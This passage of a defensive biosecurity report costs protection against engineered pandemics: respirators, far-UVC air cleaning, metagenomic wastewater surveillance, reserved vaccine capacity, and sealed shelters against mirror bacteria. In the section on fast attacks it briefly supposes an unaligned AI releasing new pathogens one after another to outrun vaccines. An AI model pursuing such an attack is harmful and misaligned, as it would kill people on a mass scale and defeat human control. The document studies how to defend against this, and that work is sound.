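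People in poor countries would find it harder to stay at home. Patel and colleagues assume that households can avoid all outside contact and have what they need delivered, but many families share water taps and toilets with their neighbors or buy food each day with that day's earnings. Farming and delivery also employ more people where there are fewer machines, so a larger share of the population would be vital workers. Most people in these countries could not afford the equipment, since a $50 respirator costs nearly a month's pay at Nigeria's minimum wage. The money would have to come from elsewhere, but the amounts in the table already include it because they cover the human side as a whole.

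Children are harder to protect. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and manufacturers size these respirators for adult workers. Smaller masks should not cost much to design, but a baby cannot safely wear a tight mask, and a toddler will not keep one on for long. Young children would have to rely on clean rooms and on adults not bringing the infection home.

### Poor fit and imperfect use

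Respirators protect people only if they fit. Snyder-Beattie says one current half-mask fits about 90% of faces at the first attempt, but a beard can spoil the seal. The Federation of American Scientists memo adds that religious norms or assistive devices prevent some people from wearing half-masks, and recommends powered respirators for them. If a tenth of the 16 million vital workers needed powered models at $600 each, they would cost $960 million, more than half-masks for the entire workforce. Fewer than a tenth would probably need them, because some people whose first half-mask leaked could try another.

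The protection factor of 200 also does not reflect the large differences between wearers. US safety regulators assign half-masks a factor of only 10, meant to approximate the protection that even poorly protected workers get. If every respirator performed at that level, two respirators and 2.5 air changes per hour would give the equivalent of 250 air changes per hour, 1/400 of the requirement.

A few badly fitting respirators can greatly raise a group's average exposure, even if the rest fit well. In an extreme example, half the workers have a protection factor of 4,000 and the other half have a factor of 10. The geometric mean, the kind of average the government tests reported, is 200. But the badly fitted half let in 10% of particles, so about 5% get through across the whole group, as if everyone had a factor of 20. Fit testing is therefore worth paying for, and Patel and colleagues recommend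 buying enough equipment to test all 16 million workers within a week.

People also take their masks off, though Patel and colleagues assume that vital workers never do so indoors except at home. If a worker wearing a mask with a factor of 200 removed it for just 1% of the time, or about six minutes in a ten-hour shift, the effective factor would fall to 67. If infectious coworkers did the same at different times, the protection with 2.5 air changes would be about 11,000 per hour, a ninth of what the formula requires. Reaching the required level would take about 22 air changes per hour. This is a better argument for air cleaning than the original formula, because clean air still protects people when their masks are off.

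Snyder-Beattie expects people to be careful if infection means almost certain death. In this view, COVID-19 killed many people but was not deadly enough to make everyone take strict precautions. But frightened workers may also stay at home. Patel and colleagues assume that only illness and death keep people from work, whereas a US government plan cited by the Federation of American Scientists projects absence rates of up to 40% in an extreme pandemic. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after catastrophes, warns that such absences could cripple vital industries that depend heavily on labor. Having respirators ready at workplaces might persuade some people to come in, but only if they trust the equipment.

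### Cleaning the air all the time

Respirators help only once somebody has noticed the outbreak and told people to wear them. Permanent air cleaning, with filters or ultraviolet light, would slow an infection that nobody had detected and would help people who could not wear respirators.

Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers usually enclose them or aim them at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet (far-UVC) lamps use shorter wavelengths, typically 222 nanometers. Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses* says this light does not get past the dead outer layer of skin or the film of tears on the eye, but can reach the inside of microbes because they are so small. A lamp can therefore treat the whole room while people are in it. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* calls far-UVC the only known technology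 that might passively limit a catastrophic pandemic before anyone knows about it.

The evidence that ultraviolet light prevents infections in everyday settings is much weaker than the evidence that it kills microbes. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) reported a randomized trial of conventional ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. Over 110 weeks, they counted 248 respiratory infections in periods with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference that could be due to chance. After the trial had been extended, they added an analysis of the trend over time, which found a statistically significant 12% reduction in infections per week. Because the lamps were only in shared areas, residents could still infect each other in their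 bedrooms.

Far-ultraviolet light did much better in one Danish care home, but the result is hard to believe. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten homes without the lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but just 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, a difference that could easily be chance. More light should not have produced a smaller benefit. The homes were not assigned at random, staff cleaned some more often than others, and one author was affiliated with the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary. Someone had also unplugged a few of the lamps, so even a passive defense needs some cooperation.

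The French RESPROTECT trial should provide better evidence. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, researchers installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and hid filters in some of the devices to block the ultraviolet light, so that neither staff nor residents could tell which were working. Homes with working devices switched to blocked ones, and vice versa, for a second winter, which ended in April 2026.

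Lamps would also have to be in a large share of buildings to stop an epidemic. MRC-IDE, an epidemic-modeling group at Imperial College London, simulated far-ultraviolet lamps in schools, workplaces and leisure venues, but not in homes. When lamps that blocked 80% of transmission covered a random tenth of the floor area, total infections fell by about 7% for an influenza-like disease and 2% for a COVID-like one. Covering at least 60% of the area, starting with the riskiest places, prevented the influenza-like epidemic. Even covering 80% of the area did not prevent the COVID-like epidemic, although it cut the peak by up to 60%.

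A more contagious disease would be harder still to stop. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, which summarizes a report by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, gives a range of 30% to 75% for how much germicidal light could reduce airborne spread. If each person with a measles-like disease would otherwise infect 15 others, a 75% reduction would mean each still infected nearly four, so people would need respirators as well as clean air.

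Permanent air cleaning for everyone would cost more than respirators for everyone. In a small room of 75 cubic meters, the cheapest far-ultraviolet lamp and the cheapest commercial filter each cost about $53 over five years for every air change per hour they provide. Filters are loud at full power, and running them at half speed roughly doubles that cost. Lamps have a clear advantage in large rooms, where their light travels farther before it reaches a wall. Bringing in and heating more outdoor air can be much more expensive. Better duct filters and enough extra air changes to reduce infection risk below 1% would multiply US schools' energy bills by about five.

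Suppose everyone on Earth has 75 cubic meters of indoor space, including their share of workplaces and schools. At $53, providing 2.5 air changes per hour would cost about $130 per person over five years, or $210 billion a year worldwide. That is about 0.2% of world output, and ten air changes per hour would cost about 0.7%. The advocacy group 1Day Sooner and the research organization Rethink Priorities estimate that upgrading the air in all US buildings would cost $120 billion to $420 billion. At the same cost per person, upgrading the whole world's buildings would take a similar share of world output, between 0.2% and 0.8% a year if the equipment lasted ten years.

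Some of that money would come back even without an attack, because cleaner air should also reduce ordinary illness. In *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026) modeled restaurants, offices and waiting rooms, and estimated that in a normal winter the benefits would be 10 to 110 times the cost in Germany and 30 to 290 times in Switzerland. Even with a tenth of those benefits, the lamps would at least break even in every setting they modeled. But these ratios come from simulated infections, and the researchers say the lamps need testing in real buildings. The return would also be lower in a bedroom than in these busy rooms, where each lamp protects many people.

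A defender could avoid much of this standing cost by preparing to clean the air only in an emergency. Snyder-Beattie suggests evaporating propylene glycol or triethylene glycol, chemicals used in fog machines and natural gas processing, which kill airborne microbes at concentrations too low to see. US production could already treat all of the country's industrial floor space and some of its homes. In studies from the 1940s, the vapor reduced airborne microbes about 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects only about a 30-fold reduction in ordinary buildings because fresh air carries the vapor away. That would still make up for the six minutes a day without a mask. Snyder-Beattie regards the vapor as extremely safe but wants more research on breathing it for long periods, and nobody has worked out how to distribute it in a crisis.

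## Detecting a new pathogen and producing a vaccine

Detecting a new pathogen earlier lets people start using barriers such as respirators when fewer of them have caught the disease. The barriers have to hold until a vaccine is available, so producing one faster shortens the time they are needed.

### A disease that spreads before anyone falls ill

In the "fast" scenario, the authorities recognize the danger at the first death. Patel and colleagues also model a "silent" scenario, in which the first death comes far too late to serve as a warning. The disease spreads through the air and always kills, but infected people show no symptoms for months or years. HIV had a similar delay. It was infecting people by 1959 at the latest, but doctors did not report an unusual cluster of cases until 1981.

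People don't stay home to avoid a disease that nobody has noticed, so Patel and colleagues assume that infections double every 1.6 days, as COVID-19 infections appeared to do in China after the government lifted its restrictions in December 2022. At that rate, one infection would grow to half of the 340 million people in the United States after about 27 doublings, or 44 days. They are unsure whether a disease could spread this fast without causing symptoms, and chose the figure to leave a margin of safety.

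The proposed warning would come at least a week before half the population has caught the disease, to leave time to hand out respirators and air cleaners. Infections would double 4.4 times in that week, so the disease would have to be detected by the time 2.4% of people have had it. The proposed threshold is rounded down to 1%, which the outbreak would reach on about day 35, nine days before the halfway point.

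The system only has to trigger precautions across the whole country, so it can take samples in a few places. It does not have to identify who is infected or where they live. A system meant to contain an outbreak in one city would need many more sampling sites.

### Reading all the genetic material in a sample

Most medical tests look for one pathogen or a short list of them. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* contrasts these tests with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can therefore detect organisms that nobody has described. Sequencing machines produce "reads", which are short stretches of genetic code. Software sets aside the familiar reads and looks for an unfamiliar one that keeps appearing. It looks for repetition because the machines sometimes misread the code but are unlikely to make the same random mistake several days in a row.

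Patel and colleagues cost two such systems. One would sequence nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day. The other would sequence wastewater from aircraft arriving at ten major international airports. In both, the alarm would sound after 100 sightings in one day of the same unfamiliar stretch. The expected number of sightings is:

sightings per day = share of people infected at the time of sampling × pathogen's share of the genetic material if everyone were infected × chance that a read from the pathogen includes the stretch × reads per day

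Wastewater results take two days. If 1% of people have the disease when the results arrive, only about 0.42% had it when the sample was taken. If everyone were infected, about one in 10,000 reads would come from the pathogen, and roughly one in 380 of those would include the right stretch. Multiplying the three numbers gives one useful read in about 900 million, so getting 100 useful reads takes 90 billion reads a day.

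| | Nasal swabs | Aircraft wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per day | 10,000 | 10 |
| Time from sample to result | 1 day | 2 days |
| Pathogen's share of reads if everyone were infected | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average length of a read | 1,000 bases | 180 bases |
| Reads required per day | 515 million | 90 billion |
| Sequencing cost per day | $172,000 | $180,000 |
| Total cost per year | $129 million | $131 million |

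The totals include staff, sample preparation and computing, which together are assumed to cost as much as the sequencing. Swabs need far fewer reads because they contain more of the pathogen and the reads are longer. But each long read costs much more, so the two systems cost nearly the same.

Patel and colleagues recommend 145 billion wastewater reads a day in the summary of their study, but their chapter on the silent scenario calculates 90 billion. The lower figure is better, since the chapter derives it step by step and bases the $131 million on it. The higher figure may come from an earlier version of the calculation, since the formula gives about 145 billion for reads of 150 bases. The summary also gives 16 million reads a day for swabs, while the chapter derives 515 million. Sequencing 145 billion reads would raise the wastewater system's cost to about $208 million a year, which would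 hardly change the defense burden.

Together the two systems would cost about $260 million a year, or 77 cents per American. At the same cost per person, covering the world would take about $6 billion a year, or 0.005% of world output. The cost could be lower, because the number of reads needed depends on the share of people infected, not the size of the population. One laboratory could serve a billion people as effectively as a million if its samples were representative. But a new disease starts in one place, and a single worldwide sample would dilute it.

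Sequencing is also getting cheaper. *NAO Updates, July 2025* (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2025) lists short reads at about $3 per billion bases and long reads at about $300. Patel and colleagues use a similar long-read price, but their short-read price works out to about $10. At $3, the wastewater system would spend $49,000 a day on sequencing instead of $180,000.

These estimates depend heavily on how much of the pathogen ends up in the samples. Patel and colleagues assume that samples would contain as much of it as they do of the virus that causes COVID-19, and they warn that this may be optimistic for wastewater. SecureBio (2025), the biosecurity organization that runs the observatory, found cold viruses harder to detect than the COVID-19 virus. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, adds that detection can depend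 more on the degree to which other microbes obscure the virus than on whose waste a laboratory samples. Swabs and wastewater are best suited to respiratory diseases. A defender would need other kinds of samples for infections that spread by other routes, and each kind would add to the standing cost.

### The price of an earlier warning

Snyder-Beattie proposes a stricter target of recognizing any new pathogen by the time 0.1% of people have caught it. If infections doubled every three days, this would give about a month's warning before most people were infected. Snyder-Beattie thinks an initial program could meet this target for less than $100 million a year.

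That budget looks too small at Patel and colleagues' prices. Wastewater sequencing would need about 600 billion reads a day and cost over $800 million a year, given a three-day doubling time and their alarm threshold of 100 sightings. At the observatory's lower price, the sequencing alone would cost about $120 million. A program could cost less than $100 million if it sounded the alarm after fewer sightings, but it would have more false alarms to investigate.

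In general, halving the share of people infected at detection doubles the sequencing required and gives warning one doubling time earlier, which is only 1.6 days for the silent pathogen. Detecting it when 0.1% of people are infected, rather than 1%, would raise the cost of the two American systems from $260 million to about $2.5 billion a year and give warning 5.3 days earlier.

Those days are worth far more than they cost. The disease kills everyone it infects unless somebody finds a treatment, so infecting 1% of Americans would mean 3.4 million deaths, and infecting 0.1% would mean 340,000. An aligned AI acting for all those people would probably buy the extra sequencing. Extending it to the whole world would cost about $59 billion a year, or 0.05% of world output.

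Faster laboratory work also gives an earlier warning. If results took a week instead of two days, infections would have grown about 21-fold since sampling instead of 2.4-fold, and the system would need nearly nine times as many reads to detect the pathogen at the same point. A defender should therefore pay for quick deliveries and night shifts before buying many more sequencing machines.

### Why outdoor air is expensive to monitor

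The United States has monitored outdoor air for biological attacks since 2003 through its BioWatch program. The program had about 600 air collectors in more than 30 cities and cost $87 million a year, according to *Perspective on Improving Environmental Monitoring of Biothreats* (Dunbar, Pillai and colleagues, 2018). Workers removed the filters by hand, usually once a day, and took them to a laboratory that tested them for a handful of known agents. Results came 12 to 36 hours after collection.

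Each collector cost about $145,000 a year and could sample only the air that reached it. A cloud of particles thins out as it travels, and the wind between tall buildings changes through the day, so a city would need a dense network to detect a release reliably. If that meant one collector for every ten square kilometers of urban land, the United States would need about 27,000. They would cost $3.9 billion a year, 30 times the price of the aircraft wastewater system, and would still detect only the agents on the list.

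Wastewater monitoring needs few sampling sites because sewers already combine waste from many people. In the summer of 2026, the testing company Biobot monitored wastewater from about 14 million people using 14 sampling sites (Matus and Harrison, 2026, *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*). A contagious disease also becomes easier to detect in sewage as it spreads, whereas a cloud in the open air becomes harder to detect as it disperses. However, air monitoring can reveal an attack before anyone falls ill or sheds the pathogen, and it may provide the only early warning of an agent that does not spread between people.

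Dunbar and 38 other specialists met to review the program and recommended giving up citywide outdoor monitoring. They preferred to monitor indoor spaces first and special events second. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) gives some support to the indoor approach. Influenza in airport air closely followed influenza in clinics across the country, with a correlation of 0.86. But the COVID-19 virus was in 98% of the air samples, and its level did not significantly track the level in wastewater, travelers' noses or clinics. Air sampling may therefore be better for detecting that a virus has arrived than for estimating how many people have it.

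### Systems running in 2026

Several countries have parts of the system that Patel and colleagues describe, but on a much smaller scale. CASPER, a network of American laboratories that includes SecureBio, was sequencing sewage from 20 cities by October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. SecureBio reports that the network has since made 1.3 trillion reads public. The aircraft wastewater system would produce that many in about two weeks.

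SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes plans to deliver results within three days of sampling and to reach 80 billion read pairs a week, with funding from the OpenAI Foundation. If a read pair counts as one read, this is about an eighth of what Patel and colleagues call for. In late 2025, SecureBio was collecting 400 to 800 swabs a week, about 1% of the 70,000 in their design.

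The US government runs larger networks, though these were developed around tests for particular pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was still publishing results from international airports in October 2026, in its *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data* (2025). The CDC's national wastewater network had relied on temporary COVID-19 money and nearly lost its funding. A spending law signed in February 2026 appears to have secured that funding for the year, according to Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026). Homeland Security officials promised "large investments" in detecting biological threats but did not name a sum, according to Wilkinson's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026).

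The UK Health Security Agency is using £3 million from a government security fund to expand a program that can test one wastewater sample for many pathogens, according to its *Sewage detectives* (2026). Barron, in *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity*, mentions an earlier British program worth £1.3 million and says dozens of countries now monitor wastewater. Swiss scientists already track influenza and COVID-19 in wastewater and want to look for unknown threats next, according to Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help spot the next pandemic* (2026).

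All of these sums are tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. Governments hold detection back by treating it as a temporary project rather than a permanent expense.

### Deciding whether to believe an alarm

An unfamiliar sequence does not show how dangerous an organism is, especially if nobody has fallen ill. BioWatch produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2012, often because harmless relatives of the agents it tests for live in soil and water.

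In 2026, Biobot repeatedly detected rubella, the virus that causes German measles, at a steady level at one of its wastewater sites. The sequence matched a strain from vaccines or laboratory work, and the sewers in that area also served a facility that makes rubella products. Matus and Harrison concluded that the virus probably came from the facility, but they had no validated wastewater test for rubella that could confirm this or rule it out.

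Biobot told its partners about worrying results within 12 hours on average. The health departments then wanted to know how confident to be in the results and what to tell the public. The Center for Health Security's *MetaBridge* (2026) argues that officials need help interpreting sequencing results, and quotes an interviewee who thinks the technology is ahead of public health agencies' capacity to manage it.

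In the silent scenario, the share of people infected rises from 1% to half in nine days, so a week spent deciding how to respond would use up most of that time. But a lockdown that halved US output would cost about $41 billion a day. A week of lockdown imposed by mistake would cost $290 billion, enough to run both of Patel and colleagues' detection systems for 1,100 years. An opponent could try to exploit this by causing false alarms.

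A defender can reduce the problem by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. According to Dunbar and colleagues, an alert telling doctors what to look for needs only modest evidence, while one that justifies giving medicine to a whole population needs a great deal. Asking people to wear respirators to work requires an amount in between. If every vital worker already had a respirator, the authorities could ask them to wear it after the first credible signal and hold off on a lockdown while laboratories checked.

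### Producing a vaccine for eight billion people

Work on a vaccine begins once laboratories have identified the pathogen. Patel and colleagues allow 130 days, with 100 to develop the vaccine, a goal in the US government's 2022 biodefense strategy, and 30 to supply it to everyone in the country. They note that developers have failed for decades to produce vaccines against some pathogens.

Large trials and the preparation for them took up most of the time spent developing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received an injection 63 days after that, in March. In December, nearly 11 months after the genome was published, Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine became the first fully tested one to be authorized.

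Regulators could cut that period sharply if infection meant almost certain death. Healthy people would reasonably accept a vaccine that had passed a small safety trial but might not work. The authorities would still be taking a risk, because a useless vaccine would waste months of production and might lead people to take off their respirators.

The vaccine would be affordable. Pfizer's first contract with the US government set a price of $19.50 a dose, while AstraZeneca sold its vaccine for around $3 in some countries. For delivery, the US Medicare program paid $40 per COVID-19 injection, and poorer countries spent far less. If delivery averaged $10 a dose, two doses for everyone on Earth would have a triggered cost of $208 billion to $472 billion, or 0.2% to 0.4% of a year's world output.

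Faster production and delivery are harder to buy. Factories made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, or 30 million a day. Producing 16 billion doses in 30 days would take 533 million a day, almost 18 times as many. Health workers would have to give the doses just as quickly, but at the peak of the COVID-19 campaign they gave about 40 million a day. If one person could give 100 injections a day, the campaign would need over five million vaccinators, all wearing respirators and many going from house to house.

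A defender could have the factories ready in advance. In 2023, the European Commission signed contracts worth about €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year, or roughly 50 euro cents per dose. Making 16 billion doses in a month requires capacity for 195 billion a year. Reserving that much at the European price would cost around $110 billion a year, or 0.09% of world output. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller contracts, and that many factories would also need stocks of vials and raw materials. However, large orders or a single-dose vaccine might lower the cost.

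Reserving the factories would be worthwhile even if an attack were fairly unlikely. A worldwide lockdown that halved output would cost about $164 billion a day. If the factories shortened it by ten days, they would save $1.6 trillion. Reserving them would therefore pay for itself if the chance of needing them were at least one in 15 each year.

### Treating people who are already infected

A vaccine usually does little for people who have already caught the disease, so they would need a drug. In the silent scenario, with detection when 1% of the population is infected, 3.4 million Americans would already have the disease, or about 80 million people worldwide if it had spread evenly.

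Treatment costs would be modest because only infected people need treatment. The US government paid about $530 for each course of Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral. At that price, treating 80 million people would cost $42 billion. Generic HIV drugs cost less than $50 per patient per year. At that price, treating the same number of people would cost less than $4 billion a year.

Discovering the drug could take much longer than producing it. Doctors had no highly effective treatment for HIV until 1996, 15 years after they reported the first cluster. A silent disease is hard to notice because symptoms take so long to appear, and without sequencing, researchers would start looking for a treatment only when people began to die. But if sequencing revealed the pathogen on day 35 and people did not fall ill for a year or more, researchers could use that time to search, and many of those already infected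 might live to receive a treatment.

### What AI-assisted design had changed by 2026

The gains in protein design that Kaelber reported continued in 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude model had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, according to Axios. A protein that binds to the right part of a virus can stop the virus from entering cells, so designing one that binds is an important early step toward a drug.

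This progress helps little with a vaccine like Moderna's, which took only two days to design. AI could help more where design is the obstacle, as it has been for HIV vaccines and many antiviral drugs. It could also help choose candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, which would make it safer to start mass production early.

AI also speeds up detection. SecureBio uses an AI system to analyze suspicious sequences, and in September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security opened a prize competition for AI methods of identifying biological threats. Faster analysis matters because each day of delay must be offset by more sequencing.

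Making and delivering a vaccine still requires growing cells, filling vials, monitoring volunteers for side effects and injecting people. A superhuman AI with many robots could speed up all of these steps, but the human body would still take about two weeks to build up protection after vaccination.

### Where a fast attack outruns the response

If nothing slowed it, the silent disease would reach half of the US population nine days after detection at the 1% level. A vaccine that took 130 days would arrive about four months too late. The barriers have to slow the disease enough for the vaccine to arrive in time.

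The table below gives the doubling time that the barriers would have to achieve to keep total infections below half the population until everyone had the vaccine. It uses a simple model in which infections grow at a steady rate.

| Infected at detection | Vaccine in 130 days | Vaccine in 60 days | Vaccine in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 days | 10.6 days | 5.3 days |
| 0.1% | 14.5 days | 6.7 days | 3.3 days |
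| 0.01% | 10.6 days | 4.9 days | 2.4 days |

A lockdown like Hubei's, with infections doubling every 3.43 days, would be just enough if detection came at 0.1% and the vaccine took 30 days. With the 130-day vaccine, the lockdown would fail even if detection came at 0.01%. Therefore, at the speeds governments now hope for, better surveillance and faster vaccines cannot replace respirators and clean air.

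An aligned AI could not accept so many deaths and would aim to make the outbreak shrink. Once the barriers achieve this, new infections keep falling even if the vaccine is late. The delay mostly means spending more money and having people wear respirators and stay at home for longer.

An unaligned AI could make the wait much longer by releasing another pathogen before the first vaccine was ready. The reserved factories could switch to the next vaccine, but researchers would have to develop it and health workers would have to visit eight billion people again. People would need the barriers for as long as new diseases arrived faster than vaccines.

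Permanent lockdown would be a far heavier burden than anything else in the response to a contagious disease. It could halve system A's output and cut its influence to a third, while all the detection and vaccine capacity described here would take less than 0.2% of world output a year. System A could avoid most of the loss from lockdown by automating more work or making workplaces safe enough for people to keep working through an outbreak.

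## Sheltering people when the environment itself is infectious

Staying at home protects people when they catch a disease from each other. It offers much less protection against a saturating pathogen, which multiplies and persists outdoors, so people catch it from the environment. Valley fever is a natural example. People in the American Southwest catch it by inhaling spores of a fungus that lives in dry soil, so even someone who avoids all company can fall ill. Most people recover, and the fungus grows only in certain regions. If a lethal pathogen filled the air everywhere, all eight billion people would need to filter every breath outdoors, and every home would have to keep outdoor air out.

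*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* calls an infectious environment the "saturating" scenario. Patel and colleagues know of no clear historical precedent for it, and the organism they give as an example of a possible cause does not exist.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Mirror bacteria would be made wholly of the opposite forms. According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), they could not evolve from existing life because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

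In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic, and urged that nobody create them without compelling evidence that the danger was not extraordinary. *Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) restates the reasoning. Vaughn Cooper contributed to the warning, and Sweere is from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of it.

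Immune systems recognize bacteria mostly by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror-image molecules do not fit the receptors. People born without one important part of this recognition system suffer severe infections from early life, and at least 40% die despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere expect a mirror infection to disable more of the immune system than these disorders do. Mirror bacteria could kill without toxins, just by continuing to grow.

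Plants and other animals also recognize bacteria by shape, so crops and wild species could be vulnerable too. Outdoors, mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly because they could use only some of the available nutrients. But the viruses that kill most ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and microbes that swallowed them would struggle to digest them. Once established, they would be almost impossible to remove. The technical report behind the 2024 warning says there is "little realistic prospect" that releasing mirror-image viruses against them would prevent the damage, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief.

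Other scientists doubt parts of this account. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) collected answers ranging from "terrified" to "not at all". One contributor, the materials scientist Richard Robinson, pointed out that nobody knows whether mirror organisms could survive outside carefully controlled conditions. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that participants in a 2025 workshop also disagreed about how quickly the immune system would respond and whether predators could eat mirror bacteria. At the workshop, the biomedical engineer Neha Kamat listed several immune defenses that do not depend on handedness and might still work, though perhaps more slowly.

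Some direct evidence suggests that the immune system could respond to mirror organisms. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made of mirror-form amino acids, and mice given a vaccine based on that coat produced antibodies against it. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) conclude that mammals would not be completely defenseless, but they doubt that this kind of response would be enough for survival. They also judge that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how bad the outcome would be, and few of the skeptics offer evidence that it would be mild.

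BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be trying to create mirror organisms. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that human scientists might be able to create them in 10 to 30 years. An AI that did research better than any person might need less time. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments had not set out policies on mirror life by the end of July.

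### How much protection a shelter needs

Patel and colleagues assume that within a year of its release, the pathogen becomes as common in outdoor air as ordinary bacteria are now, about one million per cubic meter. A half-liter breath would then contain about 500. They assume an average of 10,000 per cubic meter over the first year, while the pathogen is still spreading, and expect no vaccine or drug until that year is over. As in the scenario of a fast-spreading disease, they assume that inhaling a single pathogen is enough to infect a person and that a person breathes one cubic meter of air an hour.

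Without protection, a person would inhale 10,000 × 1 × 8,760 hours, or about 88 million pathogens, in the first year. Keeping the average to one therefore takes an overall protection factor of about 100 million. The total depends on where people spend their time:

pathogens inhaled = outdoor concentration × air breathed per hour × (hours outdoors ÷ suit's factor + hours in inner shelter ÷ inner shelter's factor + hours in outer shelter ÷ (outer shelter's factor × respirator's factor))

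The proposed shelter would keep its air pressure high so that air leaks only outward, the reverse of a high-containment laboratory, which keeps its pressure low so that nothing escapes. Fans would push outdoor air through two high-grade filters into a sealed building, where people would work in half-mask respirators. Inside, tents with another filter and still higher pressure would let people eat and sleep without respirators. Anyone coming in would pass through an airlock that cleaned the air and disinfected surfaces.

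A shelter's protection factor depends on how much clean air enters, how much dirty air leaks in, and how quickly a separate filter cleans the air already inside. With all three flows measured in air changes per hour:

shelter's factor = (supply + leakage + indoor cleaning) ÷ (supply × share of particles that pass the filters + leakage)

Patel and colleagues assume that each filter lets through one particle in 10,000, so two in a row let through one in 100 million. With one air change per hour of supply, one of indoor cleaning and no leaks, the outer shelter has a protection factor of 2 ÷ 0.00000001, or 200 million. The tent multiplies this by 20,000, to four trillion.

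The table applies these factors to a worker who spends 12 hours a day in the tent, eight in the outer shelter and four outdoors. It uses Snyder-Beattie's estimate of about one million for the suit's factor.

| Where the worker is | Hours per year | Protection factor | Pathogens inhaled in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, no respirator | 4,380 | 4 trillion | 0.00001 |
| Outer shelter, half-mask | 2,920 | 40 billion | 0.0007 |
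| Outdoors, full suit | 1,460 | 1 million | 14.6 |

Nearly all the danger comes from going outside. To limit exposure to one pathogen a year, the worker would need a suit with a protection factor of 14.6 million. Patel and colleagues give a requirement of 43.8 million, but that figure matches 4,380 hours outdoors rather than the 1,460 they specify. They doubt that any respirator that filters outdoor air could meet the requirement. A gastight suit that recirculates its own air should exchange none with the outside, but they have no estimate of how well such suits perform in practice. With a protection factor of one million, the worker could spend 100 hours a year outdoors, or about 16 minutes a day.

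An average of one pathogen per worker would still infect most workers, as in the fast-spreading disease scenario, so an aligned AI would aim for about 100 times more protection.

### The trouble with leaks

The outer shelter's factor of 200 million depends on having no inward leaks. If outdoor air leaked in at one-thousandth of an air change per hour, the factor would fall to about 2,000, and someone working there in a half-mask would inhale about 73 pathogens in the first year. To keep that worker within the limit, a house of 250 cubic meters would have to admit less than four liters of unfiltered air an hour.

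Raising the pressure inside a building can keep outdoor air from leaking in, but only if the building is already well sealed. The passive-house standard for energy-efficient homes allows leakage of 0.6 air changes per hour at a test pressure of 50 pascals. By a standard leakage formula, a fan supplying one air change per hour would raise the pressure in such a house by about 110 pascals, enough to resist a wind of roughly 50 kilometers an hour. Many ordinary houses leak ten air changes per hour at the test pressure. The same fan would raise their pressure by only about 1.5 pascals, and a breeze at walking pace could push outdoor air in.

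Patel and colleagues do not know of any structure that has passed a test at the required level. They are unsure how well high indoor pressure stops leaks in large buildings, in wind, or when a door opens. Filters in series may also protect less than multiplying their individual protection factors implies, as experiments at Los Alamos suggested in the 1970s. The military has tents with filtered air, but many of their test results are not public.

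Even measuring such protection would be hard. If a shelter had a protection factor of 100 million and testers filled the air around it with ten million particles per cubic meter, they would find one particle in every ten cubic meters of indoor air. Patel and colleagues recommend a one-month review of the classified test results, followed by six months of research costing tens of millions of dollars. This is negligible compared with the cost of building shelters that do not work.

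Insects and mice could carry the pathogen indoors, as could airborne particles, and people would have to disinfect everything they brought inside. Boiling, cooking and filtering should make water and stored food safe, although Patel and colleagues are not confident that these methods are enough.

### What shelter would cost per person

The widely deployed version of the shelter is a kit for ordinary homes, with sealing materials, a filtered fan that fits a doorway and a tent for one room. Patel and colleagues do not estimate its cost. Based roughly on the prices of similar equipment, a household of four might pay about $4,000, or $1,000 per person, for filters, a fan, sealant, a tent, an airlock and a battery. But sealing an old house to the passive-house standard can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so $10,000 per person is also plausible.

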